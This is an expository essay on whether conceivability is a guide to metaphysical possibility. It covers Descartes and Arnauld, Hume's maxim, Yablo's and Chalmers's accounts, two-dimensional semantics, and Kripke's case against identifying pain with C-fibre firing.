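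Ichikawa and Jarvis face the same step from coherence to metaphysical possibility in the Gettier case. They argue that the step is safe there, because Kripke's examples of coherent impossibilities depend on names, natural kinds, or what things must be made of. No one could plausibly discover that "know" and "truly and justifiably believe" refer to the same relation. They suggest that if something is conceptually possible but metaphysically impossible, we can coherently describe an empirical discovery that would show it to be impossible. For water that is not H<sub>2</sub>O, the discovery is that our water is H<sub>2</sub>O. A physicalist who says that zombies are also conceptually possible but metaphysically impossible would then have to describe such a discovery for zombies. The physicalist can instead reject this claim, which assumes that the only coherent impossibilities are those that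 a discovery could expose.

### Learning from impossible cases

Physicists seem to learn from cases that break the laws of nature. The Flemish engineer Simon Stevin imagined a chain lying over a frictionless wedge with two slopes, and asked which way it would slide. Suppose we join the chain's ends with extra links underneath. The hanging part pulls equally on both sides, so if the chain slid at all, it would keep circling for ever. Stevin took perpetual motion to be impossible and concluded that the chain stays still.

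No wedge is perfectly frictionless, but Stevin did not break the matching rule. The laws that govern weights on slopes don't require friction, and real wedges can come ever closer to frictionless. He also needed the sliding chain to be impossible, because he set out to prove that it was.

Mathematicians go further when they prove something by contradiction. To prove that there are infinitely many primes, we can suppose that there are finitely many and derive a contradiction. The supposition is impossible in every sense, and the purpose of the proof is to show this.

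An impossible case can't test a theory the way the stopped clock does, though. If the case is impossible in the relevant sense, line 1 of Williamson's argument is false, and line 2 is useless because the opposite verdict is equally true. On the standard account, which David Lewis developed, a counterfactual about an impossible situation is automatically true, because there are no worlds where its first half is true and its second half false. So "If 8,633 had been prime, pigs would have flown" is true, and so is "If 8,633 had been prime, pigs would not have flown".

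Some philosophers reject Lewis's view that every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true. Thomas Hobbes thought he could construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which is impossible. Daniel Nolan remarks that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. This seems true, and "They would have cared" seems false. Nolan and others account for the difference by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones. Williamson defends the standard account and thinks we are misled by a rule of thumb that works well for ordinary counterfactuals.

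If Nolan is right, we can learn from impossible cases what depends on what. Someone who believes that in every possible world God exists and cruelty is wrong may still ask whether cruelty would have been wrong if there had been no God. Looking at possible worlds won't help, because on their view God exists in all of them. But if they judge that cruelty would still have been wrong, they have a reason to deny that its wrongness depends on God. They can make this judgement and still hold that God's existence and the wrongness of cruelty are both necessary.

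## What it is to conceive of something

Nobody can create a zombie to test whether zombies are possible, so the claim that they are rests on our being able to conceive of them. Philosophers have long disagreed about what conceiving involves. In his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes said he could clearly and distinctly understand himself as something that thinks and takes up no space, and his body as something that takes up space and does not think. He believed that God could bring about anything he understood in this way, so his mind could exist without his body. Since nothing can exist without itself, he concluded that his mind and his body were separate things.

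### Arnauld's triangle

The French theologian Antoine Arnauld replied in a set of objections that Descartes published with the book. If a triangle has the diameter of a semicircle as one side and its third corner on the curve, the angle at that corner is always a right angle. Arnauld imagined someone who knows this but doubts Pythagoras's theorem, which states that the square on the longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two sides. This person clearly understands that the triangle is right-angled but doubts that it has the Pythagorean property, so they could reason as Descartes did and conclude that God could make a right-angled triangle without that property. But the theorem rules out such a triangle. Arnauld asked how Descartes knew that he was not making the same mistake about his mind.

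Descartes answered that the person in Arnauld's example leaves the Pythagorean property out of their thought but cannot clearly understand a right-angled triangle that lacks it. For example, if the two shorter sides are 3 and 4 and meet at a right angle, a side of length 6 will not close the triangle, because the gap is exactly 5. By contrast, Descartes thought he could understand the mind as a complete thing while denying that it had any of the features of a body.

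Later accounts of conceiving rely on the difference between leaving something out of a thought and thinking of it as absent. But this distinction doesn't fully answer Arnauld, because a person can believe they clearly understand a thing without some property when they have only overlooked the connection between the two. Steffensen (2015), in *Conceivability and the Epistemology of Modality*, reads Arnauld's objection as being about this confusion and argues that Descartes failed to answer it.

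### Hume's maxim and Reid's objection

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume called it an established maxim that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". We can imagine a golden mountain, so there could be one. Hume used the maxim to argue that no cause has to have its usual effect, since we can always conceive of a different effect, or none, following it.

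Another Scottish philosopher, Thomas Reid, rejected the maxim in 1785. He argued that every necessary truth has an impossible opposite, and that anyone who understands one understands the other. If you know that two and three must make five, you also grasp the claim that they don't. Reid added that it is easy to conceive that some fraction is exactly the ratio between the side of a square and its diagonal, though this is impossible. Suppose the diagonal is a/b times the side, with the fraction in its lowest terms. By Pythagoras's theorem, a² = 2b², so a is even. Then a² is divisible by 4, so b² is even and b is too, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction was in its lowest terms.

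Reid's argument about two and three shows only that we can *understand* impossible statements. Hume could agree, since understanding the words "two and three make six" does not require imagining anything. The fraction is a harder case for him, because someone who has not seen the proof may feel that they are contemplating a real possibility. To defend the maxim, Hume needs a standard for what counts as conceiving, and the fraction must not meet it.

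### Yablo's test

The best-known modern test comes from Yablo's *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993). A statement is conceivable for you if you can imagine a world that you take to make it true. You don't have to imagine the whole world in detail. For example, "There is a blue swan" is conceivable for you if you can imagine someone dipping a swan in blue paint and you take that to be a world with a blue swan. A statement is inconceivable for you if you take every world you can imagine to make it false.

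Some statements are neither conceivable nor inconceivable, and Yablo calls these undecidable. His main example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. You may be unable to rule out either the conjecture or its negation, but Yablo says that no thought experiment he can perform makes the conjecture seem possible or impossible to him.

He gives another example with two flowers called Jacob and Esau. One is real and the other is a wax copy, and you cannot tell which is which. For all you know, Jacob is real and could sprout new petals, or it is wax and could not. You can imagine Jacob sprouting petals if you assume it is real, but until you know what it is made of, it doesn't appear to you that Jacob itself could do so.

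Yablo therefore distinguishes conceiving of something from being unable to rule it out. If being unable to rule something out were good evidence that it is possible, the people who knew least about a subject would have the most evidence about what is possible in it. You can also conceive of things you have ruled out, such as a world in which you were never born. Yablo thinks that critics who read Descartes as arguing from mere doubt are uncharitable. Early in the *Meditations*, Descartes found that he could doubt whether God exists, but he never concluded that God might not have existed.

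For Yablo, conceiving of something is defeasible evidence that it is possible, meaning that further information can override the evidence. He compares conceiving with seeing. Seeing a bird on a fence gives you a reason to believe that a bird is there, although it might be a model.

One objection to inferring that something is possible from conceiving of it is that the reasoning is circular. People who conceived of impossible things would have stopped if they had known the things were impossible, so you apparently need to know that something is possible before you can trust your conceiving of it. Yablo replies that, by the same argument, we could not trust our eyes until we had ruled out every possible illusion, when in fact we need to rule out only the errors we have some reason to suspect. This is a good reply to a general doubt, but the comparison with seeing is limited because, as the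 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Yablo himself thinks we understand how our eyes deceive us much better than how we go wrong about what is possible.

### Chalmers's two distinctions

Chalmers wanted a stronger result than Yablo's, so he distinguished several meanings of "conceivability" in search of one that *guarantees* possibility.

A statement is prima facie conceivable for a person if it seems conceivable to them after some thought. It is ideally conceivable if it is conceivable on the basis of reasoning that no better reasoning could overturn.

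Chalmers also distinguishes between negative and positive conceivability. A statement is negatively conceivable if a priori reasoning does not rule it out. It is positively conceivable if someone can coherently imagine a situation that verifies it. (He draws a third distinction, between imagining a situation as the way things actually are and as a way they might have been, to deal with cases like water and H<sub>2</sub>O.)

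| Kind of conceivability | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prima facie negative | After some thought, the person cannot rule the statement out a priori | Some fraction is the exact ratio between the side and diagonal of a square, for someone who has not seen the proof |
| Prima facie positive | The person imagines a situation that seems coherent and seems to verify the statement | Infinitely many Grim Reapers all keep their appointments, for someone who has not spotted the contradiction |
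| Ideal negative | No a priori reasoning could rule the statement out | Some creature sees colours that vary in twelve dimensions |
| Ideal positive | Someone could coherently imagine a situation that verifies the statement, and no better reasoning would undermine this | A pig flies |

Human colour experience varies in three dimensions: hue, saturation and brightness. We can't rule out a creature whose colour experience varies in twelve, but we can't imagine what it would be like to see as it does. So for us, the statement that such a creature exists is negatively conceivable but not positively conceivable. Chalmers thinks that a being with richer experiences could probably imagine seeing this way, which would make the statement ideally conceivable in the positive sense too.

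Positive conceivability implies negative conceivability, because if you can coherently imagine a situation that verifies a statement, a priori reasoning cannot rule the statement out. The reverse does not hold, at least for prima facie conceivability, so being unable to refute a story is weaker evidence than being able to imagine it. Chalmers thinks positive conceivability is also closer to what philosophers have usually meant by "conceivable". But it is harder to define, and he says his account clarifies the idea without reducing it to simpler ones.

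### Imagining that something is true

Imagining a situation, in Chalmers's sense, doesn't require a mental picture. We can imagine an invisible being that has no effect on anything we perceive, even though a picture of a room would look the same whether or not the being was there. Descartes made a similar point about a thousand-sided figure, which we understand even though our mental picture of it is no different from our picture of a ten-thousand-sided one.

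A situation is *coherently imagined* if you could fill in any missing details without revealing a contradiction. An impossible staircase in a drawing doesn't meet this requirement. Four flights of stairs form a square, and each seems to lead up to the next. Every corner looks fine, but if you try to write down the heights of the corners, the last flight has to climb to a point lower than where it began.

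An imagined situation *verifies* a statement if reflecting on the situation reveals that the statement is true in it. The situation does not verify the statement if you could coherently suppose that the situation was real and the statement false. If you imagine a trial in which several honest witnesses testify that the butler committed the murder, you have imagined strong evidence against him, but you haven't yet imagined that he did it, because the witnesses could be mistaken. If you add that he is guilty, the situation verifies the statement that he committed the murder.

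The story is harder to repair in mathematics. Someone who imagines an expert announcing a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture has imagined only evidence that the conjecture is false, like the person who pictured a mathematician announcing that 8,633 is prime. Adding "and the expert is right" does not help, because this only repeats the claim that the person was supposed to be imagining.

Even imagining that a computer has approved a proof of a statement is not enough to imagine the statement being true. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In Lean's arithmetic of natural numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. The misleading version asks for two primes whose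 sum minus the target number is 0. The primes 3 and 3 work for every even number from 6 upwards, since 6 minus 20, for example, counts as 0. All six checking programs correctly accepted the proof, because it does prove the statement Karazoupis gave them. But that statement is not Goldbach's conjecture, so a person who imagined only the label and the computer's approval would not have imagined the conjecture being true.

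### Goldbach and Riemann

Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture for even numbers up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, in work cited in *An intermediate conjecture between Goldbach and Dubner* (2026). This does not settle the question, since there are infinitely many even numbers. *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture* (2026) announces a proof, but Karazoupis still described the statement as a conjecture in December 2026, and it seems right to treat it as open.

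Either the conjecture or its negation is impossible, yet thinking about them does not seem to rule out either. If "conceivable" means prima facie negatively conceivable, then one of them is a conceivable impossibility, though we don't know which.

The case is much weaker against positive conceivability. To imagine that the conjecture is false, you would have to imagine a particular even number that is not the sum of two primes, and be able to fill in the details. If you choose 100, you can picture someone failing to find a suitable pair of primes, but once you list the primes below 100, you find that 3 and 97 add up to it. Any real counterexample would have at least 19 digits, and nobody fills in that many details in imagination. It is also hard to see how anyone could imagine the conjecture holding for every even number without a proof.

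The Riemann hypothesis shows how this kind of uncertainty can end. In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a claim that implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. For 167 years nobody could prove or refute it. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

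The negation of the Riemann hypothesis was therefore impossible all along. Until November 2026 it was negatively conceivable in the prima facie sense, even for the best mathematicians. It was never ideally conceivable, because that depends on what reasoning could show, not on whether anyone has done the reasoning. This matches Kripke's remark that a truth can be a priori even for someone who learns it from a computer. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code, so most people who accept it rely on the computer's check.

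Chalmers points out that the details of an imagined situation are usually irrelevant to a mathematical claim. If we have a proof, we can count any situation as verifying the claim, because it is true whatever else happens. Without a proof, imagining more events won't help. Reid was therefore right that conceiving is of little use in deciding what is possible in mathematics.

Whenever something turns out to be impossible, defenders of conceivability can say that nobody had really conceived of it, so a critic may suspect them of protecting their view by definition. This would be a serious problem if they could apply their test only after learning whether the thing was possible. But Yablo said in 1993 that neither Goldbach's conjecture nor its negation was conceivable, without knowing which was true. The suspicion is more reasonable about the Grim Reapers, because people do seem to imagine that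 story, and it takes an argument to convince them that they have not imagined it coherently.

### Can anyone use the ideal notion?

Chalmers deals with the Grim Reapers story by requiring ideal conceivability, which the story lacks. But nobody is an ideal reasoner, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether humans ever meet the required conditions. If we don't, then even if everything ideally conceivable is possible, that won't help us find out what is possible.

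Ideal conceivability may also be an empty notion. Chalmers admits that a perfect reasoner may not be possible, since for every reasoner there may be a better one. He therefore defines ideal conceivability without appealing to one. A statement is ideally conceivable if some possible thinker could find it conceivable, with a justification that no better reasoning would defeat. He adds that "better reasoning" must not mean reasoning better at discovering what is possible, because the link between conceivability and possibility would then be trivial.

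He also replies that philosophers already accept similar idealisations. It is a priori that 8,633 is not prime, even for someone who cannot divide, because the definition of apriority concerns what reasoning can establish, not what a given person can do. Philosophers also generally hold that you don't know something if better reasoning would defeat your justification for believing it. If these notions make sense, the ideal notion of conceivability should too.

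This seems a good answer to the charge of emptiness in ordinary cases, but it is less convincing where the idealisation has to go far beyond anything we could do. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but no finite being could find a proof. Then no finite being could rule out its negation, which would seem to pass the test even though it is impossible. Chalmers replies that some possible reasoner might know the answer, perhaps one that could check every number at once. He borrows Bertrand Russell's description of our inability to complete an infinite task as a "mere medical impossibility". Chalmers accepts that this raises difficult questions about which idealisations are legitimate, but he sees no strong reason to believe that there are mathematical truths that no possible reasoner could know.

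The charge that real thinkers can't use the notion is harder to answer. Steffensen distinguishes two ways of attacking an argument from conceivability. A critic can attack the step from conceivability to possibility by offering something conceivable but impossible, or can deny that we can tell whether we have really conceived of something. A stricter test of conceivability makes the first attack harder but the second easier. By Yablo's test, you can usually tell whether you have conceived of something, but what you have conceived may be impossible. If Chalmers is right, whatever you ideally conceive of is possible in the sense that concerns him, but you may be wrong that you have ideally conceived of it.

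Real thinkers can still have evidence that a statement is ideally conceivable. They can look for contradictions, fill in more detail about the imagined situation, and ask whether it verifies the statement or only contains evidence for it. Chalmers thinks that prima facie positive conceivability that survives such scrutiny is an extremely good guide to ideal conceivability. He finds very few cases where it has failed, and suggests that Frege's belief that there is a class for every condition may be one.

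The amount of scrutiny a statement has survived is less informative about whether it is possible when the statement is only negatively conceivable. Many talented people have failed to refute the negation of the Riemann hypothesis over 167 years, but their failure did not make that negation possible. Similarly, if philosophers have only failed to find a contradiction in the description of a zombie, that is weak evidence that zombies are possible. Chalmers's case is stronger if, as he believes, we can also imagine a situation in which someone's physical duplicate has no experience, and can fill in the details without discovering that we merely left the experience out of what we imagined.

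## From conceiving to possibility: the two-dimensional account

You can conceive of water not being H<sub>2</sub>O, and reasoning alone would never show you that you had made a mistake. But if Kripke and Putnam are right, water could not have been anything else. So a statement can be conceivable even to an ideal reasoner though it could not have been true.

Kripke thought that people who seem to imagine water without hydrogen are imagining something possible but describing it wrongly. Another liquid with all the features by which we recognise water could have filled the lakes, and anyone who pictures this is likely to call that liquid water. He gave a similar explanation for heat, which physicists identify with the motion of molecules. Someone who seems to imagine heat without moving molecules is imagining something else that causes the sensation of heat.

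Yablo (1998), in *Textbook Kripkeanism & the Open Texture of Concepts*, describes the general view that many philosophers took from this, without claiming that Kripke held it. On this view there are "illusions of possibility, if you like, but no outright delusions". Whenever you coherently conceive of something, something is possible, though perhaps not the situation you described. If there is no similar situation that you could have mistaken for the one you described, then the one you described is possible. With his two-dimensional account, Chalmers tries to state this idea precisely and defend it.

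### Two ways of considering a world

Consider the world in which XYZ fills the lakes. We can ask two questions about it, and they have different answers:

- Suppose that our own world turns out to be like this. Is water XYZ? Yes. If chemists announced tomorrow that the lakes had contained XYZ all along, we would conclude that water is XYZ.
- Suppose that our lakes contain H<sub>2</sub>O, as they do, but that XYZ had filled them instead. Would water have been XYZ? No, if Kripke and Putnam are right.

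We answer the first question by considering the XYZ world as actual, and the second by considering it as counterfactual. We use both approaches in everyday speech. Nobody knows who Jack the Ripper was, but if Prince Albert Victor committed the murders, he was Jack the Ripper. Suppose that the murderer was in fact a butcher. If the prince had committed the murders instead, Jack the Ripper would have been an innocent butcher.

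The primary intension of a statement gives its truth-value in each possible world considered as actual, and its secondary intension gives its truth-value in each world considered as counterfactual. A world verifies a statement if the statement's primary intension is true there, and satisfies it if its secondary intension is true there. So the XYZ world verifies "Water is not H<sub>2</sub>O" but does not satisfy it. When philosophers ask whether something is metaphysically possible, they are normally asking about secondary intensions.

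On Chalmers's definition, the primary intension of a statement S is true in a world W if it is a priori that if W is actual, then S. The description of W has to use words that apply in the same way whichever world is actual. It must not contain the word "water", for example, because that would settle the answer in advance.

The description must also say where you are. If a universe contains both Earth and Twin Earth, "Water is H<sub>2</sub>O" is true for someone on Earth and false for someone on Twin Earth. Chalmers therefore uses centred worlds, which are worlds with one individual and one time marked. To consider a centred world as actual is to suppose that you are the marked individual and that the marked time is now.

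### The table for "water is H<sub>2</sub>O"

The account is two-dimensional because the truth-value of a statement can depend on two worlds. Elga (1998), in *A Conceivability Argument*, represents it as a function f(c, w), where c is the world in which someone makes the statement and w is the world the statement describes. For "Water is H<sub>2</sub>O", the values are:

| | Describing our world | Describing the XYZ world |
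|---|---|---|
| **Our world is actual** | true | true |
| **The XYZ world is actual** | false | false |

The top row is the secondary intension, because our world is in fact the actual one. It contains only "true", so water is necessarily H<sub>2</sub>O. The diagonal is the primary intension, f(w, w), since each entry on it treats the same world as both the actual one and the one described. It contains both "true" and "false", so the primary intension is contingent. The bottom row is what the secondary intension would be if we lived in the XYZ world. Speakers there can correctly say that water could not have been H<sub>2</sub>O.

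The table explains how someone can understand a necessary truth without being able to work out that it is true. Competent speakers know how to fill in both rows, but they can't tell by reasoning alone which row corresponds to their own world, so chemists had to discover which one it was.

"Water is the liquid that fills the lakes" has a different pattern if we pick out water by that description. It is true in the top left and bottom right cells and false in the other two. The diagonal contains only "true", so the statement is a priori, but the top row is mixed because something else could have filled the lakes. Kripke's stick and Evans's "Julius" examples follow the same pattern.

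The table for a word may differ between people who use it. The astronomer Le Verrier might use "Neptune" for whatever disturbs the orbit of Uranus, while a friend uses it for whatever Le Verrier calls "Neptune". The friend can then conceive of Neptune not disturbing Uranus, but Le Verrier cannot. Chalmers therefore relativises conceivability and primary possibility to a speaker.

### Chalmers's two theses

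A statement is primarily conceivable if you can conceive that it is *actually* true, and secondarily conceivable if you can conceive that it *might have been* true. "Water is not H<sub>2</sub>O" is primarily but not secondarily conceivable. Chalmers thinks it plausible that ideal secondary conceivability also guarantees possibility, but applying that test to this statement requires knowledge of chemistry as well as reasoning.

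A statement is primarily possible if at least one centred metaphysically possible world verifies it. It is secondarily possible if at least one possible world satisfies it. Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, states two theses:

- CP+: If a statement is ideally conceivable in the primary and positive sense, then it is primarily possible.
- CP−: If a statement is ideally conceivable in the primary and negative sense, then it is primarily possible.

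According to CP+, if someone could coherently imagine a situation that verifies a statement, and no better reasoning would undermine this, then some possible world verifies the statement. According to CP−, some possible world verifies a statement if no a priori reasoning could rule the statement out. CP− implies CP+, because whatever is positively conceivable is also negatively conceivable.

Some theories would make CP− false without affecting CP+. For example, a few philosophers think there is an exact number of hairs below which a man is bald, although nobody could ever work out what it is. If so, there is a number *n* for which reasoning rules out neither "A man with *n* hairs is bald" nor "A man with *n* hairs is not bald", though one of them is impossible. This is not a counterexample to CP+, because no imagined situation verifies one statement rather than the other. Chalmers finds this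 theory of baldness implausible. He calls CP+ "almost certainly true" and CP− "very likely true".

The water example does not refute either thesis. "Water is not H<sub>2</sub>O" is primarily conceivable, so the theses imply only that some possible world verifies it, and the XYZ world does. "Hesperus is not Phosphorus" is also primarily conceivable, and it is verified by a world with one planet in the evening sky and another in the morning sky. A counterexample would have to be an ideally conceivable statement that no possible world verifies, and none of Kripke's examples is such a statement.

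This defence is limited, because showing that something is primarily possible is often not enough for a thought experiment to succeed. The XYZ world verifies "Water is not H<sub>2</sub>O" but doesn't refute the claim that water is necessarily H<sub>2</sub>O. To refute the claim that a sentence is metaphysically necessary, a philosopher needs a world that *satisfies* the sentence's negation.

If a statement has the same primary and secondary intension, any world that verifies it also satisfies it. "Someone has a justified true belief without knowledge" is plausibly such a statement. Unlike what we count as water, what we count as knowledge in an imagined world doesn't seem to depend on a hidden fact about our own world, such as its chemistry. A defender of the stopped-clock case can therefore infer metaphysical possibility directly from conceivability. The zombie case needs more care, because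 words such as "mass" may work more like "water".

### Strong necessities

Kripke's a posteriori necessities have contingent primary intensions. A strong necessity would be an a posteriori truth whose primary and secondary intensions are both necessary. Reasoning alone could not establish it, even though every possible world would verify it.

| Statement | A priori? | Primary intension | Secondary intension |
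|---|---|---|---|
| 9 is greater than 7 | yes | necessary | necessary |
| If Julius exists, Julius invented the zip | yes | necessary | contingent |
| Nixon won the 1968 election | no | contingent | contingent |
| Water is H<sub>2</sub>O | no | contingent | necessary |
| An omniscient being exists, on one theist view | no | necessary | necessary |

The last row is Chalmers's example. Some theists hold that an omniscient being exists in every possible world, but that nobody can prove this by reasoning. If they are right, "There is an omniscient being" differs from "Water is H<sub>2</sub>O", because "omniscient" refers to the same thing whichever world is actual. Any world that verified "There is no omniscient being" would therefore also satisfy it, and on this view no world satisfies it.

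If reasoning cannot rule out a statement but no possible world verifies it, the negation of that statement is a strong necessity. CP− is equivalent to the claim that there are no strong necessities, and CP+ to the claim that there are none whose negation someone could coherently imagine being true.

The view that the laws of nature are necessary comes in two versions, and only the more extreme one conflicts with these theses. On the milder version, a world with other laws contains schmass instead of mass. That world, considered as actual, verifies "Mass obeys different laws", just as the XYZ world verifies "Water is XYZ". On the extreme version, no possible world contains schmass, so every possible world has our laws. The laws would then be strong necessities. Chalmers sees no reason to accept the extreme version, because the Kripkean arguments for necessary laws support at most the milder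 one.

### Cases without a look-alike

Kripke suggested that when a necessary truth seems contingent, someone with the same kind of evidence could have made the same kind of statement and said something false. Chalmers gives two counterexamples to this explanation and offers a different account.

Suppose the colour experience now at the centre of my visual field is blue, and I introduce "Bill" as a rigid name for it. "Bill is blue" is then necessary, but I need experience to know it. Anyone with the same experiences who introduced a name in the same way would also be naming blue, so their statement would be true. Now let "L" be a rigid name for the number 1 if there are languages and for 0 if there are none. "L is greater than 0" is also necessary and a posteriori, but nobody could say it falsely, because saying it requires a language.

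On Chalmers's definition of a primary intension, a world can verify a statement that nobody in that world makes. A world without languages, considered as actual, verifies "L is not greater than 0". A centred world where the marked individual sees only red verifies "Bill is not blue". Elga's function, which depends on what a speaker in each world would be saying, gives the right results for water but not for these cases.

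Wright's *Counter-Conceivability Again* (2018) raises other cases that Kripke's explanation does not seem to cover. Wright can imagine discovering that he came from another planet, like Superman, and that the people he calls his parents adopted him. If Kripke is right about origins, Wright could not have had different parents. But he does not seem to be imagining someone else who resembles him, because he does not identify himself by his features and just imagines having the relevant experiences.

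His other case is a mathematician who doubts Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and vividly imagines someone finding a counterexample. The mathematician is not confusing Fermat's theorem with a similar one.

Bob Hale replied that the mathematician imagines only that people *believe* they have found a counterexample, and that Wright imagines only misleading evidence about his birth. Nobody can find out something false, Hale argued, so if whatever we conceive is possible, we cannot conceive of finding out something impossible. Wright agrees that this follows if conceivability implies possibility. But he points out that conceiving can help us find out whether something is possible only if we can tell real conceiving from apparent conceiving before we know the answer.

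The two-dimensional account seems to handle both of Wright's cases. The mathematician's story is not ideally conceivable, because reasoning can rule out a counterexample to Fermat's theorem. A centred world whose marked individual came from another planet verifies "I came from another planet", whether or not that individual looks like Wright.

Wright, however, draws the more general lesson that a concept can leave open the nature of what it refers to. The ordinary concept of water doesn't specify its composition, and the concept "I" doesn't specify a person's origins. So you can clearly conceive of water itself being something other than H<sub>2</sub>O, without confusing it with another liquid, even though this is impossible. On Chalmers's view, some possible world always verifies what you conceived. Wright thinks that nothing guarantees this, and that a physicalist can say the concept of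 pain doesn't specify pain's physical nature.

### Is the diagonal a priori?

The bottom right cell of the table contains "false" only if we can know a priori that water is not H<sub>2</sub>O if the XYZ world is actual. In *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, Block and Stalnaker (1999) deny that conditionals of this general kind are a priori. When chemists identify water with H<sub>2</sub>O, they rely on more than the meaning of the word "water". They could have supposed that water and H<sub>2</sub>O are two things that always occur together, but they prefer the simpler hypothesis that they are one thing. Block and Stalnaker doubt that this preference for simplicity is a priori. Even a full account of every particle does not strictly rule out a further, non-physical liquid in the lakes.

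Chalmers and Jackson (2001) defend the a priori link in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*. Their description includes all the physical truths, the truths about everyone's experiences, the speaker's own place in the world, and a clause that there is nothing further, which excludes the extra liquid. Someone who knew all this could work out what the liquid in the lakes is made of, how it looks and behaves, and where it is in relation to themselves. They would not need an explicit definition of "water", just as we don't need a definition of knowledge to judge that the woman with the stopped clock doesn't know the time.

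Polger explains in *H2O, ‘Water’, and Transparent Reduction* that the dispute matters because some arguments against physicalism depend on a contrast between consciousness and cases like water. If the facts about water don't follow a priori from physics either, it is less striking that the facts about consciousness don't.

For water, Chalmers and Jackson seem to have the better case, because it is hard to say what further evidence anyone could want. Yablo's objection is about words whose use is less settled. He borrows an example from Mark Wilson about druids who have never seen an aeroplane. They may classify it as a "bird" if they first see one flying overhead, but may not if they first find one crashed in the jungle. In both cases they mean the same by "bird" at the start, and the facts about aeroplanes are the same. So understanding the word, together with all the facts, doesn't seem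 to determine whether the druids' world verifies "Some birds are made of metal".

Yablo thinks that many other things influence how people apply their words to new cases, such as their current projects and how much they value simple theories. If so, two well-informed people could reach different verdicts about the same world without either being mistaken, and there would be no fact about whether the world belongs to the primary intension.

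Chalmers answers that if reason leaves the choice open, the statement about metal birds was neither true nor false before the druids chose, and their choice made the word more precise. This is convincing for the druids, but less so when informed people disagree about whether two things that always occur together are the same thing. Philosophers in the 1950s argued over whether pain is identical to a type of nerve activity, and they didn't seem to be choosing how to use a word.

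### Must there always be a world?

Even if all the conditionals are a priori, it isn't obvious why every statement that reasoning leaves open must be verified by some possible world. Yablo points out that you understand a statement if you know what a world would have to be like for it to be true, whether or not you know that any such world exists.

Elga develops the point with a statement of the form "C and D". Someone may be able to tell whether a world verifies C only when they think of it under one description, and whether it verifies D only under another. They might not realise that both descriptions pick out the same world, just as someone might know a neighbour by sight and a radio presenter by voice without realising they are the same person. They could then understand "C and D" and be unable to rule it out, although no possible world verifies it.

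Chalmers gives a positive argument that this never happens for ideal reasoners. We use possible worlds to describe what people believe, to make sense of "what if" questions, and to explain which inferences are rational. For example, a physicist comparing rival laws of nature considers many coherent hypotheses, of which at most one is correct. These uses require a world for every ideally conceivable hypothesis. Those worlds, together with the two intensions and ordinary empirical facts, are enough to explain Kripke's necessities. Someone who believes in strong necessities must add a second, narrower kind of possibility that nothing else requires, and Chalmers thinks we have no good reason to add it.

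Elga agrees that we should not accept two basic kinds of possibility for worlds, but he denies that strong necessities commit us to them. We can describe the beliefs of someone who believes something impossible by using abstract objects that resemble worlds, without supposing that things could have been as those objects represent them. We need a method like this anyway for people with false beliefs about mathematics. Chalmers replies that these worlds are well behaved, since no statement is both true and false in them. Elga answers that this means only that we could treat them as possible without technical trouble, and gives us no reason to do so.

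Elga seems right that a world's usefulness for describing beliefs doesn't show that it is possible. But anyone who uses this reply against a particular thought experiment should explain why the case is impossible. Otherwise they could dismiss any coherent story in the same way.

Yablo instead gives up the guarantee and treats conceiving only as defeasible evidence of possibility. You lose this evidence if someone gives you reason to suspect that some fact makes what you conceived impossible, and that you could conceive of it because you did not know that fact. In his example, medieval thinkers could conceive of cold-blooded dolphins only because they did not know that dolphins are mammals, or that mammals must be warm-blooded.

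On this view, a critic doesn't have to find another possible world that the thinker misdescribed. The critic may not even know in advance what sort of fact to look for. Before biologists discovered genes, Yablo notes, nobody would have expected experiments with peas to help show which kinds of animal reproduction are possible. Still, his rule requires a reason to suspect that such a fact exists. The bare chance of one turning up would count equally against every claim about what is possible, including the claim that someone could read the right time from a stopped clock.

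## The zombie argument, premise by premise

Kripke could explain why people seem to imagine water without hydrogen, because another liquid could have looked and tasted just like water. He argued that a physicalist cannot explain in the same way why pain seems separable from anything in the body, and defenders of the zombie argument still rely on his reason.

### Why there is no fool's pain

Many physicalists identified pain with the stimulation of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, much as physicists identify heat with the motion of molecules. These physicalists usually thought the identity was contingent, like the fact that the inventor of bifocals was the first US Postmaster General. Kripke replied that "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" are both rigid designators, so if pain is C-fibre stimulation, the identity is necessary and neither could have occurred without the other. His argument works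 the same way for any other physical state.

Yet it seems that C-fibres could have fired without any pain, so the physicalist must explain why this seems possible when it is not. The same question about heat is easy to answer, because we pick out heat by the sensation it causes, and molecules could have moved without causing that sensation. The matching explanation for pain would be that C-fibres could have fired without feeling like pain. But if nothing feels like pain, there is no pain, so the physicalist would be admitting that C-fibres could have fired without pain after all. There also could not be "fool's pain", as there is fool's gold, because any state that feels exactly like pain is pain.

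Kripke also made this point with a story about creation. To create heat, God only has to make molecules move, although he has to do more to make creatures feel it. Suppose God has made a creature with C-fibres and stimulated them. If he can still choose whether the creature feels pain, a tickle or nothing, then pain is something more than the stimulation of C-fibres.

Some physicalists say that a brain state counts as a pain because of its causes and effects, such as being caused by a pinprick and making you pull your hand away. On this view, the same state could have occurred without those causes and effects, and so without being a pain. Kripke thought this was absurd, because it implies that the very pain you have now could have existed without being a sensation at all.

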